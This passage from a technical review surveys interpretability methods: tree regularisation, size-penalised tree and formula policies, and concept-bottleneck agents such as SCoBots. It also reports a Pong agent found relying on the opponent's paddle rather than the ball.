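The surrogate learns from pairs, each containing a set of weights Wⱼ and the true average path length Ω(Wⱼ). It minimises Σ(Ω(Wⱼ) − Ω̂(Wⱼ))², plus a small L2 penalty on its own weights. Each training step of the main network supplies only one pair, so Wu and colleagues make up for the early shortage by adding pairs from randomly chosen weights and from networks trained without the penalty. Because the main network's weights later drift away from those in the older pairs, they discard old pairs and retrain the surrogate at intervals, which were 25 epochs (passes through the training examples) in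 the medical and speech tasks. A surrogate with 25 hidden units worked well, but one with 100 fitted the recent pairs very closely and soon lost accuracy as the main network changed.

In a follow-up paper, *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) report that the surrogate's accuracy depended heavily on settings such as the learning rate, and that repeated runs often ended with different networks. They improved the surrogate's accuracy by blending recent sets of weights into 100 to 1,000 artificial ones and calculating the true path length for each, which cut its mean squared error from 0.069 to 0.015. The tree-fitting program also added noise because it examined a random selection of input features and could produce different trees from the same answers. In a separate comparison, fixing the program's random seed cut the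 error from 0.116 to 0.024.

### Results on prediction tasks

In the simplest test, the network must classify points in a square as above or below a parabola. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 points, deliberately mislabelled 10% of those near the curve, and trained a network much larger than the problem required. They repeated the training with L1, L2 and tree penalties at many values of λ. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

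No value of λ for L1 or L2 gave a network that was both accurate and easy for a small tree to copy. As λ rose, the L1 and L2 networks became too simple to follow the parabola. The tree penalty did better at average path lengths below 5, because it pushed the network towards a boundary made of horizontal and vertical segments. Each segment corresponds to a question about one coordinate, so a small tree can roughly follow the curve with a few questions.

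The remaining tasks involve sequences, and the main network is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which carries a memory from one time step to the next. One synthetic task has 100 sequences of 50 steps, with 14 yes-or-no features at each step. Half of the features come from a process that affects the answer and half from an irrelevant one. The correct answer is yes only when the relevant process is in the first of its five hidden states and the first feature is on. The network reached an AUC of about 0.9 at an average path length of 10 with the tree penalty, but needed a path length of more than 25 with L1 or L2. Under a strong penalty, the imitating tree had three questions, which matched the true rule.

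The three practical tasks are larger:

- The sepsis data cover 11,786 intensive-care patients, with 35 measurements an hour. The network predicts five outcomes, including death in hospital and the use of a ventilator.
- The HIV data cover 53,236 patients at intervals of four to six months. The network predicts 15 outcomes, such as whether a therapy succeeds and whether the patient has trouble taking the medicine as directed.
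- The speech data contain 6,303 recorded sequences from 630 speakers. At each moment, the network decides whether the sound is a stop consonant such as "b" or "g".

At short path lengths, the tree penalty gave a higher AUC than L1 or L2 on the sepsis, speech and HIV datasets. The advantage was 0.05 to 0.1 for sepsis at path lengths of 2 to 10, and about the same for speech at path lengths of 20 to 30. For one HIV outcome, a dangerously low count of immune cells, the advantage was 0.03 to 0.15 at path lengths of 10 to 15. For another HIV outcome, trouble taking medicine, every method did poorly at short path lengths.

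The table below compares networks trained with the tree penalty, networks trained without it, and decision trees trained directly on the data. Each cell gives the AUC and then the average path length. For sepsis and HIV, the path length is a total over several outcomes. The penalised networks are examples trained with some of the stronger penalties tested.

| Task | Network without penalty | Network with tree penalty | Standalone tree |
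| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic sequences | 0.93, 37 | 0.91, 9 | 0.92, 29 |
| Sepsis, ventilator | 0.88, 94 | 0.83, 48 | 0.85, 76 |
| HIV, death | 0.82, 67 | 0.82, 50 | 0.76, 62 |
| Speech, stop consonants | 0.96, 69 | 0.90, 28 | 0.87, 59 |

The loss of performance varies widely between tasks. For predicting deaths among HIV patients, the penalty shortened the path by a quarter with almost no loss of accuracy. The speech network's AUC fell by 0.06, and its path still had 28 questions, slightly more than the 25 that Wu and colleagues consider few enough to work through by hand. Raising λ further shortened that path to 17 questions but sharply reduced the AUC, to 0.71.

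Besides using L1 or L2, a designer could use a smaller network. In the full sepsis results, a GRU with 5 memory units and no penalty had a total path length of 45 and an AUC of 0.88 for ventilators, and it beat the penalised 100-unit network in the table on all five outcomes. The test set had only 294 patients, so small differences mean little, but this comparison weakens the case for the penalty on that task. For HIV, the penalised network did better than a 5-unit network, which scored only 0.68 on deaths with a path length of 58. The penalty also helped with sepsis at shorter path lengths. At a total of 26 questions, the penalised network had an AUC of 0.68 for ventilators, while a one-unit network with a total of 32 did no better than chance.

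Wu and colleagues report even shorter paths for a hybrid in which a GRU corrects the predictions of a hidden Markov model, which assigns each time step to one of a limited number of states. On speech, one hybrid reached an AUC of 0.93 with an average path length of 10. But Ω covered only the GRU's contribution, and a tree fitted to the predictions of a 50-state Markov model alone had an average path length of 64. They justify excluding the Markov model by arguing that people can inspect each of its states. That may be reasonable, but it means the penalty does not measure most of the hybrid's complexity.

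### Faithfulness, stability and cost

The trees did not always agree with the networks they imitated. Wu and colleagues measured fidelity, the percentage of test examples on which the two agreed, as 81% for in-hospital deaths among sepsis patients, 85% for speech and 93% for several other outcomes. Some disagreement is to be expected, because the trees they print use only the current step's inputs, while the GRU can also use information from earlier steps.

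A tree's high fidelity to a network is less impressive when the network nearly always gives the same answer. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2021) includes a sepsis tree for the maximum dose of a drug that raises blood pressure. The network it imitates gave the same answer in 99,243 of 100,852 cases, so a tree with no splits that always gave that answer would have matched the network 98% of the time.

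A sepsis specialist told Wu and colleagues that the trees helped him understand what the networks might be doing and decide whether to trust them. The tree for ventilators made sense to him because it used measures of breathing. The tree for deaths in hospital was stranger because it gave some young patients without organ failure a high risk and some young patients with organ failure a low one. This led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data. Here a short tree exposed a questionable rule, but the evidence comes from one expert's comments rather than a controlled study of human understanding.

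Under a strong penalty, 7 of 10 runs on the synthetic task produced trees with the same structure, and the other three produced similar trees. The 2019 report of unreliable runs suggests that this stability does not hold for every task and setting.

The extra computing time depends mainly on how often the surrogate is retrained. On speech, an epoch that included retraining took 3,977 seconds, compared with 2,116 for L2. With retraining spread over 25 epochs, the average was 2,191 seconds per epoch, about 4% more than L2. Wu and colleagues describe the overhead as less than double, but for sepsis an epoch with retraining took 2,015 seconds instead of 822, about two and a half times as long. In *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, which presented the method to AI safety researchers, Barnett called the near-doubling a crucial flaw. Infrequent retraining largely resolves this problem, provided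 the surrogate remains accurate between retrainings.

### Separate trees for separate regions

A single tree has to describe the network's behaviour on every input. Doctors in intensive care do not expect one rule to suit both low-risk and high-risk patients, and a network that has to fit one small tree may become inaccurate for both. The network may also keep a complicated rule for one group and give everyone in another group the same answer, since this lowers the average path length. Wu and colleagues responded in 2019 with regional tree regularisation, in which experts divide the inputs into meaningful regions, such as levels of severity, and a separate tree is fitted in each.

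Adding up the path lengths of the regions turned out to be a poor penalty. Training reduced the total by making the network trivial in one region while leaving another complicated. Wu and colleagues instead penalised only the worst region:

Ω(W) = max over regions r of PathLength_r(W)

where PathLength_r is the average path length in region r. This kept the regions balanced but slowed training. Whenever the network became simpler in one region, another became the worst, and the two could alternate for a long time. On four public datasets, training took about 900 epochs, nine times as long as with other regularisers. They fixed this with SparseMax, a function that spreads the penalty over the few most complicated regions and ignores the rest.

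In a test with five regions, Wu and colleagues trained networks on 250 noisy points and evaluated them on 5,000 others. Without any penalty, accuracy was 83.0% and the average path length was 17.9. A single global tree penalty gave 84.5% accuracy with a path length of 6.3. Penalising the sum over regions gave 91.7% and 10.1, and SparseMax gave 93.1% and 8.2. The global penalty produced the shortest paths, but it did so by smoothing out differences between regions that mattered for accuracy.

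The regional penalty also gave better combinations of accuracy and path length on data from intensive care and HIV treatment. Fidelity averaged 89% across six datasets. One clinician compared two trees for a high-risk group of HIV patients, one from a regionally regularised network and one trained directly on the group's data. He preferred the network's tree because its questions captured more genetic information about the virus, which he could use to reason about drug resistance.

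### Objections

Alex Flint had hoped that tree regularisation would produce networks that a simple explanation could describe accurately. He was disappointed, objecting that the penalty makes a network's outputs resemble a tree's but not its internal structure. The tree therefore offers no real insight into how the network works, which he thinks people should have before they trust it. The definition of Ω supports his objection, because two networks that give the same answers on the reference set receive the same penalty even if they compute those answers differently. The surrogate takes the weights as input, but only to predict a number that depends on the outputs.

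Easier inspection, which Barnett hoped for, would answer Flint, but Wu and colleagues did not test whether the insides of their networks became easier to understand. Their result is more useful to a doctor checking a network's predictions on ordinary patients than to someone who wants to know what it would do in an unfamiliar situation.

Flint also pointed to the 10 to 15% of cases in which the tree and network disagree. The tree does not help explain these cases, which may be the ones people most want to understand. A commenter on Barnett's post asked what happens if something goes wrong in one of them, and Barnett replied that he did not have a good answer ready.

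Wu and colleagues argue that perfect fidelity would be undesirable, since the network should be free to use more complicated reasoning on examples that a small tree handles badly. A designer can raise fidelity by increasing λ, but this lowers accuracy. A designer could also run the tree alongside the network and refer every disagreement to a person. This would at least identify the unexplained cases, though in a busy hospital one case in ten might be too many to review.

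The same commenters asked why anyone should keep the network if the tree is good enough. One suggested treating the method as a clever way to train decision trees, with the neural network as an intermediate stage where gradient descent works well. The published comparisons do not settle this, because they compare a standalone tree's accuracy with that of the regularised network rather than that of the imitating tree, which is the accuracy a person gets by working through the imitating tree.

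The two objections are connected. A network and its imitating tree are equally accurate wherever they give the same answer, so any advantage the network has in yes-or-no accuracy must come from decisions where they disagree, which the tree does not explain. Without that advantage, there is little reason to keep the network.

On complex tasks, an accurate network may have no small tree that imitates it well. A commenter on Barnett's post predicted that image classification would need large trees even with regularisation. Wu and colleagues accept that it is unreasonable to assume a tree can be both small and faithful in a complex enough domain, and offer the regional version as a partial solution. In their experiments with handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, the network receives the pixels, but the tree uses the average brightness of boxes within the image to avoid questions about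 individual pixels. Small trees did better under the tree penalty than under L1 or L2, but their questions are still about the brightness of boxes rather than parts of the clothing, such as sleeves or collars.

### What a version for policies would need

A limited search found no experiment that trained a reinforcement-learning agent with this penalty. In principle, adapting the penalty would take only a small change. The tree would predict the policy's most likely action instead of a yes or no, and training would maximise J(π) − λΩ(π). The difficulties arise because the agent influences its own data.

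Designers would first have to choose the reference states. If they used the states the agent had recently visited, the agent could lower the average by avoiding places where its rule is complicated, as the hospital robot does by staying out of the ward. The regional penalty would help, because the ward's longer rule would set the maximum even if the robot rarely went there. The designers would also have to store ward states in case the robot stopped going there. As in the DAgger method, those states should include some that the tree would reach if it controlled the robot.

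Imitating a policy with a memory would require more than a list of states. Suppose the robot remembers that a corridor was blocked ten minutes ago and takes another route. A tree given only the current sensor readings will either predict the wrong route or rely on a feature that happens to coincide with the detour. Adding the last hundred readings to its input would supply the missing information but make the tree much harder to follow. A short summary, such as whether the corridor was blocked, would be better if the designers could work out in advance what the robot needed to remember.

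The tree and the surrogate would probably need updating more often than every 25 epochs. In supervised learning, the reference set is fixed, so a given set of weights always has the same path length, apart from any randomness in fitting the tree. If the reference states change as the agent explores, a path length calculated earlier may no longer be correct, even for the same weights. If Ω depended on the states that the policy itself visits, blending recent weights to make extra training pairs would also take more computation, because each of up to 1,000 artificial policies would have to run in the environment. Running them all on the same stored states would take less computation but be less accurate.

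Fitting small trees frequently is feasible. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) updates a policy that is itself a tree once per batch of experience. The surrogate is likely to be a greater obstacle, because of both its training time and its size. In the intensive-care experiments of Wu and colleagues, preparing 1,000 pairs took about 6 seconds and training the surrogate on them took 21 seconds, while an ordinary epoch with L2 took 2.4 seconds. A surrogate with 25 hidden units, each taking every weight of the main network as an input, has about 25 times as many weights as that network. That is manageable for the largest HIV network, which has 54,700 weights, but a policy with 10 million weights would need a surrogate with about 250 million.

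Fidelity would have to be much higher than in the prediction tasks. Suppose a tree matches a policy in 89% of states, the average for the regional method, and disagreements are independent. The tree then has a 31% chance of matching the policy through 10 decisions, and about a 1 in 115,000 chance through 100. For a 90% chance of matching it through all 100, the tree would need a fidelity of about 99.9% per decision. The independence assumption is crude, because one error can lead to unfamiliar states where more errors follow. But many disagreements are harmless, like choosing a different direct route across the grid.

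A better measure would therefore give more weight to disagreements that reduce the return. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021) does something similar when it fits a tree to a policy network that has already finished training. This is a post-hoc method, so the network has no incentive to become simpler, but its way of scoring errors could carry over to a regulariser. It chooses the tree T that minimises:

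Σ [−A(s, T(s)) + α · 1(T(s) ≠ π*(s))]

The sum runs over states s visited by the trained policy π*. The advantage A(s, T(s)) is the difference in expected return between taking the tree's action once and then following π*, and following π* from the start. The last term adds a fixed amount α whenever the tree and the network choose different actions. If α is zero, the penalty for a disagreement is only as large as the change in expected return it would cause.

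However, the paper reports that fitting the same data takes a larger tree when using the advantage alone than when copying the network's actions. Using the advantage alone also ignores the difference between the states that the tree and the network visit, so it works only when the tree is large. The α term reduces this problem by drawing the tree back towards the network's choices. If a regulariser scored errors in this way, concentrating on the decisions that matter most for the return could likewise make the imitating tree longer. *Conservative Q-Improvement* (Roth, Topin and colleagues, 2019) avoids imitating a network by making the policy itself a tree and enlarging it only when the estimated return would rise by enough.

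## Policies built as trees or formulas, with a penalty on size

In tree regularisation, a network chooses the actions and people read a tree that only approximates it. Designers can avoid this approximation error by using a tree or formula as the policy itself, as Conservative Q-Improvement does with a tree, and penalising or limiting its size. The policy may earn a lower return, though, and even a small one may be hard to read.

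### A soft tree for maintaining bridges

*Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (Moayyedi and Yang, 2026) trains a tree to decide how to maintain steel girder bridges in a simulation. The inputs, s₁ to s₄, are the shares of a bridge's girders in each of four conditions, from best to worst. Each year the policy picks one of five actions, with costs in monetary units per foot of girder: do nothing (0), maintain (10), repair (100), rehabilitate (1,000) or replace (2,000). Neglected girders deteriorate, which raises the yearly risk of a failure costing 100,000. The agent tries to minimise the sum of maintenance costs and failure risk over 200 years, discounted at 3% a year.

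Gradient descent can't train an ordinary decision tree, because yes-or-no questions give no usable gradient. A soft decision tree gets around this by sending each input down both branches with different probabilities. The probability of taking the right-hand branch at a question is:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·s + b)/T))

Here w·s is a weighted sum of the four proportions, b sets the threshold and T is a number called the temperature. Each leaf stores a score for every action, and the policy combines the leaves, weighting each by the probability of reaching it. The weighted sum lets each question compare several inputs at once, whereas a question in a standard tree tests only one.

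At T = 1 the probability changes gradually as the input changes, which gives usable gradients. At T = 0.01 it is nearly always 0 or 1, so replacing the soft question with a yes-or-no question has little effect. Moayyedi and Yang therefore lower T from 1 to 0.01 during training. They tested this on a classification problem with two inputs and four classes. With T fixed at 1, converting the soft tree into an ordinary one cut its accuracy from 90.4% to 83.1%. With T lowered gradually, accuracy fell only from 91.85% to 91.80%. A tree trained at T = 0.01 from the start reached 77.6% before conversion.

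The size penalty Ω is an L1 term on the weights w of all the questions, but not on the thresholds b. After training, a program converts the tree and simplifies it in three steps. It first deletes any question whose weights are negligible compared with its threshold, since every input gets the same answer there. It then removes branches that could be reached only through contradictory answers. Finally, it merges leaves when both answers to a question lead to the same action.

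The penalty measures the size of the weights, not the number of questions. Halving both w and b leaves a yes-or-no question unchanged but halves its contribution to Ω. In the soft tree, smaller weights make the question more gradual, but the falling temperature can compensate. Training could therefore lower the penalty somewhat without making the final tree simpler.

### Costs at three values of λ

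Moayyedi and Yang tested each policy on 1,000 simulated episodes with random starting conditions. Lower costs are better.

| Policy | Average cost | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neural network | 1,541 | 640 |
| Soft tree, λ = 0.001 | 1,582 | 712 |
| Soft tree, λ = 0.01 | 1,577 | 696 |
| Soft tree, λ = 0.1 | 3,754 | 433 |
| Simplified tree from λ = 0.01 | 1,594 | 730 |

At λ = 0.01, the soft tree's average cost was 2.4% higher than the network's, and the simplified tree's was 3.5% higher. Each average has a standard error of 20 to 23, so the differences are not much larger than chance variation.

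At λ = 0.1 the cost more than doubled. At the paper's prices and deterioration rates, repairing every bridge every year, whatever its condition, would cost between about 3,650 and 3,760 on average, depending on whether the first year is discounted, with a standard deviation of about 440. The result at λ = 0.1 is so close to this that the penalty had probably eliminated every question, leaving a policy that ignores the bridge's condition. With λ ten times smaller, the simplification was nearly harmless, and Moayyedi and Yang report no values in between.

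The soft tree started with 1,023 questions and 9,216 adjustable numbers, about twice as many numbers as the network. Simplification at λ = 0.01 left a single question:

repair if 5.72s₁ − 0.663s₂ − 3.88 ≤ 0; otherwise maintain

The second weight has little effect. In practice, the rule is to repair whenever less than about 70% of the girder is in the best condition, though the threshold varies between 68% and 71%.

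This policy never rehabilitates or replaces anything, however badly the bridge has deteriorated, but an engineer can see that and change it. Moayyedi and Yang added a rule that orders rehabilitation when more than 10% of the girder is in the worst condition. In a fresh test the average cost fell from 1,591 to 1,561, which could be chance but at least shows that the edit did no harm. Both versions cost less than two conventional readable policies, one based on thresholds for structural reliability (1,759) and the other on the bridge's most common condition (2,133).

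It is unclear how much of the simplicity came from the penalty. Moayyedi and Yang do not report the size of the simplified tree at λ = 0.001 or without a penalty. In their classification test, the second simplification step removed many questions even when the program treated no weights as negligible. The maintenance problem may also have been easy, since two of the five actions were enough for a good policy.

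### How a hard restriction relates to a penalty

Many designers restrict the form of the policy instead of penalising it. A restriction is equivalent to a penalty with a very large λ, provided that Ω is zero for every permitted policy. Suppose Ω is 0 for trees and 1 for everything else, and that the best network earns a return of 100 and the best tree 90. At λ = 5 the network scores 95 after the penalty, still more than the tree. Once λ exceeds 10 the tree scores higher, and raising λ further doesn't change the choice. If Ω instead measures how far a policy is from the permitted form, a slight deviation may incur only a very small penalty, so the penalty becomes a strict restriction only in the limit as λ goes to infinity.

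As λ grows, a penalty on total size favours the smallest possible policy, which always takes the same action. To get the equivalent of a ten-question limit, a designer would instead penalise only questions beyond the tenth, with Ω = max(0, size − 10).

A size penalty may also be unable to select the size a designer wants. Suppose the best trees with one, two and three questions earn returns of 50, 60 and 90. The three-question tree scores highest if λ is below 20 per question, and the one-question tree does if λ is above 20. No value of λ selects the two-question tree, but a limit of two questions does. A limit is therefore more convenient for a designer who knows how long a rule the staff can use, while a penalty suits one who can say how much return a shorter rule is worth. The designers of the bridge policy used both methods, permitting only trees and letting a penalty influence the size.

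### Searching for a program

*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) is a well-known early example of a hard restriction. A designer writes a "sketch", a grammar that defines the permitted programs, and the computer searches for a good program within it. For a simulated racing car with 29 sensors, the sketch allowed if-then-else rules that switch between PID controllers. A PID controller is a standard engineering formula that adjusts a control according to the current error, its recent total and how fast it is changing.

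Searching directly for the program with the highest reward is difficult, because a small edit to a program can change its reward erratically. Verma and colleagues therefore trained a neural network first and searched for programs that imitated it. As in DAgger, they kept adding situations that the program itself had reached to the data used for imitation.

On the easier of two tracks, the network took 54 seconds a lap and the program took 62. The gap widened on the harder track, where the network took 110 seconds and the program took 159. A search with no network to imitate found a program that took 127 seconds on the easier track, but after twelve hours it had found none that could finish the harder one. Without the sketch, the search failed on both tracks.

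The published acceleration program uses only two sensors, for engine speed and position across the track. Its two branches use the same controller with different target speeds. The normalised engine speed target is 0.44 when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track and 0.40 otherwise. An engineer could check this in a few minutes. The programs also steered more smoothly than the networks and completed four unfamiliar tracks on which the networks crashed. Verma and colleagues suggest that a well-designed sketch can act as a regulariser, in the usual sense of helping a policy generalise.

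They also favoured small programs without choosing a λ. If two programs had lap times within one second of each other, the computer kept the one with fewer if statements. This amounts to choosing the simplest program in a Rashomon set.

### Small experts and lists of rules

A single formula is often too crude for a walking robot. *SMOSE* (Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues) divides the work among eight linear formulas called experts. At each step a linear router scores the experts and gives control to the highest-scoring one, so following a decision requires reading only the router and one expert. The training penalty, weighted by λ = 0.1, is meant to keep all eight experts in use rather than to limit the policy's size, which the designers fixed by choosing the number of experts.

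Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles*, limit the number of rules instead. Each action has up to ten if-then rules, and each rule has a positive or negative weight. The agent adds up the weights of the rules that apply to the current state and picks the action with the highest total:

Q(s,a) = Σᵢ βₐ,ᵢ φₐ,ᵢ(s)

Here φ is 1 if the rule's condition holds and 0 otherwise, and β is the rule's weight. During training, a program repeatedly removes the rule with the smallest weight and searches for a better one to replace it, so the number of rules stays constant.

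The method did well on most of seven small tasks. It matched a neural network on a cliff-side maze (−13 for both) and in blackjack (0.464 for both), and came within 0.2 points of it on Mountain Car, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. On Taxi, where the agent collects and delivers a passenger, it scored −21.5, against 3.3 for the neural network and 10.6 for a plain table of values. Yang and colleagues attribute the low Taxi score to the fixed number of rules. But adding rules doesn't always help. When they tried between 5 and 50 rules per action on Mountain Car, 10 gave the highest reward and 50 the highest success rate.

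### Copying a network into a formula

Policy distillation trains a simple policy to copy an already trained network, which designers can then discard. The copy in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) is a softmax regression, which calculates a weighted sum of the inputs for each action and turns the sums into probabilities.

A simple formula can't copy everything, so Dispoto and colleagues make it concentrate on decisions that matter for the return. In the states the network visited, training tries to maximise:

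Σₐ π(a|s)A(s,a) − η Σₐ (π(a|s) − π_E(a|s))²

The first term favours actions with a high advantage A over following the network. The second term, weighted by η, keeps the copy's action probabilities close to those of the network, π_E. Training needs only a fixed set of recorded episodes, whereas DAgger has to keep querying the network.

One test involved balancing a pole on a cart with 100 possible actions, many of which applied the same force. Plain copying treats actions with the same force as different, even though they have the same advantage. Adding the advantage term raised the average return and reduced its variation over six runs. Plain copying worked just as well on a version of Mountain Car with 50 levels of force, where small errors do less harm.

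Dispoto and colleagues also distilled a formula from an agent that used many market features to trade a financial asset. Two weights came to dominate the formula, and they summarised it in one rule: buy if the volume of buy orders at the best price exceeds the volume of sell orders, and otherwise sell short. In a simulation without transaction costs, they found the formula's profits satisfactory compared with the original agent's. The rule approximates the formula, and they do not report its profits separately.

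### Whether a small policy is a readable one

These methods treat a small or simply structured policy as a readable one. The formulas in *ReShap* are a good test of that assumption, because the paper prints them in full. It distils networks for several games into linear formulas and trees. In LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft gently, one of the policies fits on two lines:

f = 1.81 − 0.0252x − 0.575y − 0.676vₓ − 2.69v_y + 1.12θ + 4.57ω − 0.536c_L − 1.12c_R

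The eight inputs are the craft's horizontal and vertical position, speed in each direction, angle, rate of rotation and whether each leg is touching the ground. The agent rounds f to the nearest whole number to choose an action: 0 for no engine, 1 for the left engine, 2 for the main engine and 3 for the right.

The formula's inputs have clear meanings, but its output does not. If some inputs point to the left engine (action 1) and others to the right (action 3), the formula may average them to 2, which fires the main engine. Small errors accumulate until the craft crashes, and the formula's return was −258% of the return of the network it copied.

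A longer version, with a separate formula for each of the four actions, kept 99.1% of the return. It contains 36 numbers, so a person has to do 32 multiplications and compare four totals to work out one decision. In one of the paper's examples, the totals are 0.82 for the left engine, 0.62 for the right, 0.50 for the main engine and −1.93 for none. The weights on horizontal speed are 18.3 for the left engine and −20.9 for the right. A person glancing at the formulas could not see that a change of just over 0.005 in that speed, from −0.184 to about −0.190, would switch the choice to the right engine.

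RoadRunner, an Atari game in which a bird flees a coyote, has 18 actions. The policy's inputs are 16 unnamed numbers produced by a vision network. A single formula again failed, earning almost nothing. With one formula per action, the policy earned 107% of one network's return and 90.5% of another's. Such a set of formulas can contain 306 numbers, and a reader can't interpret a term such as −0.587x₁₄ without knowing what x₁₄ detects. The formulas lose little performance in this case, but they make the policy only slightly easier to understand.

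*ReShap* prints its trees only to a depth of three questions but measures the return of the full trees, whose size it does not give. In LunarLander, a full tree kept 81.8% of the return of the same network, but the printed version is a different policy from the one that earned this score.

Even the people who design small policies can misread them. Moayyedi and Yang explain that under their rule, maintenance may be enough if the best condition is more common than the second-best. Yet their formula gives repair as the action for a bridge with 60% of its girders in the best condition and 20% in the second-best. Vincze and colleagues print both a formula and a chart of weights for one of the experts that control a two-jointed arm. Two terms have opposite signs in the formula and the chart, and the explanation relies on the formula. Another expert mostly pushes the arm away from its target. Vincze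 and colleagues suggest that this "likely builds momentum" for later steps, which is a guess about a plan spanning several experts.

Additive rules are also easy to misread one at a time, because the choice depends on each action's total. Yang and colleagues discuss a blackjack rule that lowers the value of standing when the dealer shows a 9 or better and the player has 20 or less. They read it as suggesting that drawing another card might be wise, but another rule raises the value of standing on 20. Their Mountain Car policy has 18 rules for a task with two inputs and three actions, though a good strategy is simply to push in the direction the car is already moving. The largest weight, −28.2 for pushing right while the car rolls left, reflects much of that strategy, but a reader has to find it among the others.

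### How size and cost grow

The number of parameters in a linear policy grows with the number of inputs times the number of actions. With n inputs and a actions, one formula per action takes a(n + 1) numbers, which gives 36 for LunarLander and 306 for RoadRunner. The softmax regression for Mountain Car has only two inputs, but it needs at least 100 weights because it chooses among 50 levels of force.

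SMOSE's published sizes fit the formula 8(n + 1)(2a + 1), where a is the number of motors. The factor of 2 apparently arises because each expert also learns how much random variation to add during training. The table compares SMOSE's returns with those of a network with about 70,000 to 77,000 parameters, trained with the same algorithm.

| Task | Inputs | Motors | Numbers in SMOSE | SMOSE return | Network return |
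| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swimmer | 8 | 2 | 360 | 45 | 69 |
| Reacher | 11 | 2 | 480 | −5.5 | −3.8 |
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | 672 | 2,816 | 2,636 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 6 | 1,872 | 4,224 | 4,358 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | 1,872 | 7,310 | 11,810 |
| Ant | 27 | 8 | 3,808 | 3,245 | 5,255 |

The policy for Ant, a four-legged robot, is more than ten times as large as the one for Swimmer, and its reward is 38% lower than the large network's. But the loss depends on more than the number of inputs and motors. Walker2d and HalfCheetah have the same number of each, yet the loss is 3% on Walker2d and 38% on HalfCheetah. Swimmer is a poor test of this loss because the large network also did badly there.

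Most of the loss on Ant seems to come from the form of the policy, since a neural network with 3,800 parameters reached a return of 4,894. On HalfCheetah, a network about the same size as SMOSE reached 8,992. Restricting each expert to a linear formula therefore reduced the return even with a similar number of parameters.

A task with many inputs can have a short solution if most of the inputs are irrelevant. The racing program needed only two of its 29 sensors to control acceleration, and two features dominated the trading formula. An L1 penalty is well suited to finding such solutions. But Moayyedi and Yang tested their penalty on only four inputs, and none of the other studies here applied a size penalty to a policy as large as the one for Ant.

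## Policies that must decide through named concepts

The RoadRunner formulas were hard to read partly because their inputs were 16 unnamed numbers. A concept bottleneck addresses this by making a network first predict named quantities, called concepts, and then choose its action from those predictions alone. In Pong, the concepts might be the ball's height, its speed and the position of each paddle.

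### The bottleneck and the concept loss

The policy has two parts, π(s) = f(g(s)). The concept predictor g turns a state, often an image, into a list of concept values, and f turns that list into an action. If f receives nothing else, the bottleneck is a hard constraint on the network's form. It guarantees that every action depends only on the concept values, but it does not give those values a meaning. For example, *Prism* (2026) sorts the internal activity of a trained Go player into clusters that nobody has named, and gives the policy only the number of the current cluster.

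The names come from a second ingredient, the concept loss. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) trains its agents to minimise:

L = L_RL + λL_C

L_RL is the usual loss, which encourages a high return. The added term L_C is the regulariser Ω, and it sums the errors between the predicted concepts and their correct labels.

The concept loss alone does not make an agent use the concepts. To improve exploration, *CDE* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a robot arm's policy to reconstruct visual concepts as a side task. The arm succeeded in 80% of attempts at a real manipulation task, but the policy can choose actions without using the concepts, so they need not explain what the arm does. Work on interpretability therefore usually combines the loss with a bottleneck.

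Even the combination leaves f unexplained, since f is often another neural network. A person then knows the inputs to the decision but not how the network weighs them.

### SCoBots on Atari games

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, make the second part readable too. In their agents, called SCoBots, a program lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position and size. Fixed formulas then calculate relations between the objects, such as distance and speed. A small neural network learns to play from these values, and a decision tree that imitates the network then replaces it. In one Skiing position, the tree steers right because the left-hand flag is more than 15 pixels away horizontally.

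SCoBots use a hard constraint. They have no concept loss because the program reads the objects directly from the game's memory. In "guided" versions, people delete concepts they consider irrelevant and sometimes add rewards. The table gives average scores over three training runs.

| Game | SCoBots | Guided SCoBots | Deep agent | Deep agent, older game version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 10,433 |
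| Bowling | 107 | 137 | 102 | 51 |
| Boxing | 97 | 69 | 90 | 100 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 33.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 13,297 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 20.9 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 1,262 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −22,983 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 |

Without guidance, SCoBots scored higher than the deep agents on seven games, tied on one and fell slightly behind on Freeway. The last column is a reason for some caution about this comparison. The newer game versions are harder because they repeat the previous action a quarter of the time, and Delfosse and colleagues also trained the deep agents on them without the usual reward clipping. A better-tuned deep agent might have closed the gap on Asterix and Kangaroo.

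Without the relations, the tree-based SCoBots did worse on six of the nine games, while the neural versions did noticeably worse on only one. This is because a network can work out a distance from two positions, but a tree that tests one number at a time can't easily do so, as with the alternating route on the grid.

### How inspection exposed a misleading cue in Pong

The unguided Pong agent scored well, but its decision tree selected moves using the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, and made little use of the ball. Delfosse and colleagues found that the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball's height with a small delay, and that the two heights had a correlation of 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may have been the more reliable guide.

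Delfosse and colleagues tested this reading by hiding the opponent while leaving it in play. Both the SCoBots and the ordinary deep agents fell to about the level of random play. Post-hoc importance maps had not revealed the problem, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks like a sensible basis for playing Pong. Hiding a paddle gives a deep network an unfamiliar picture, which could itself cause errors, so they also tried a version in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. The results on the two versions led them to question whether importance maps are faithful.

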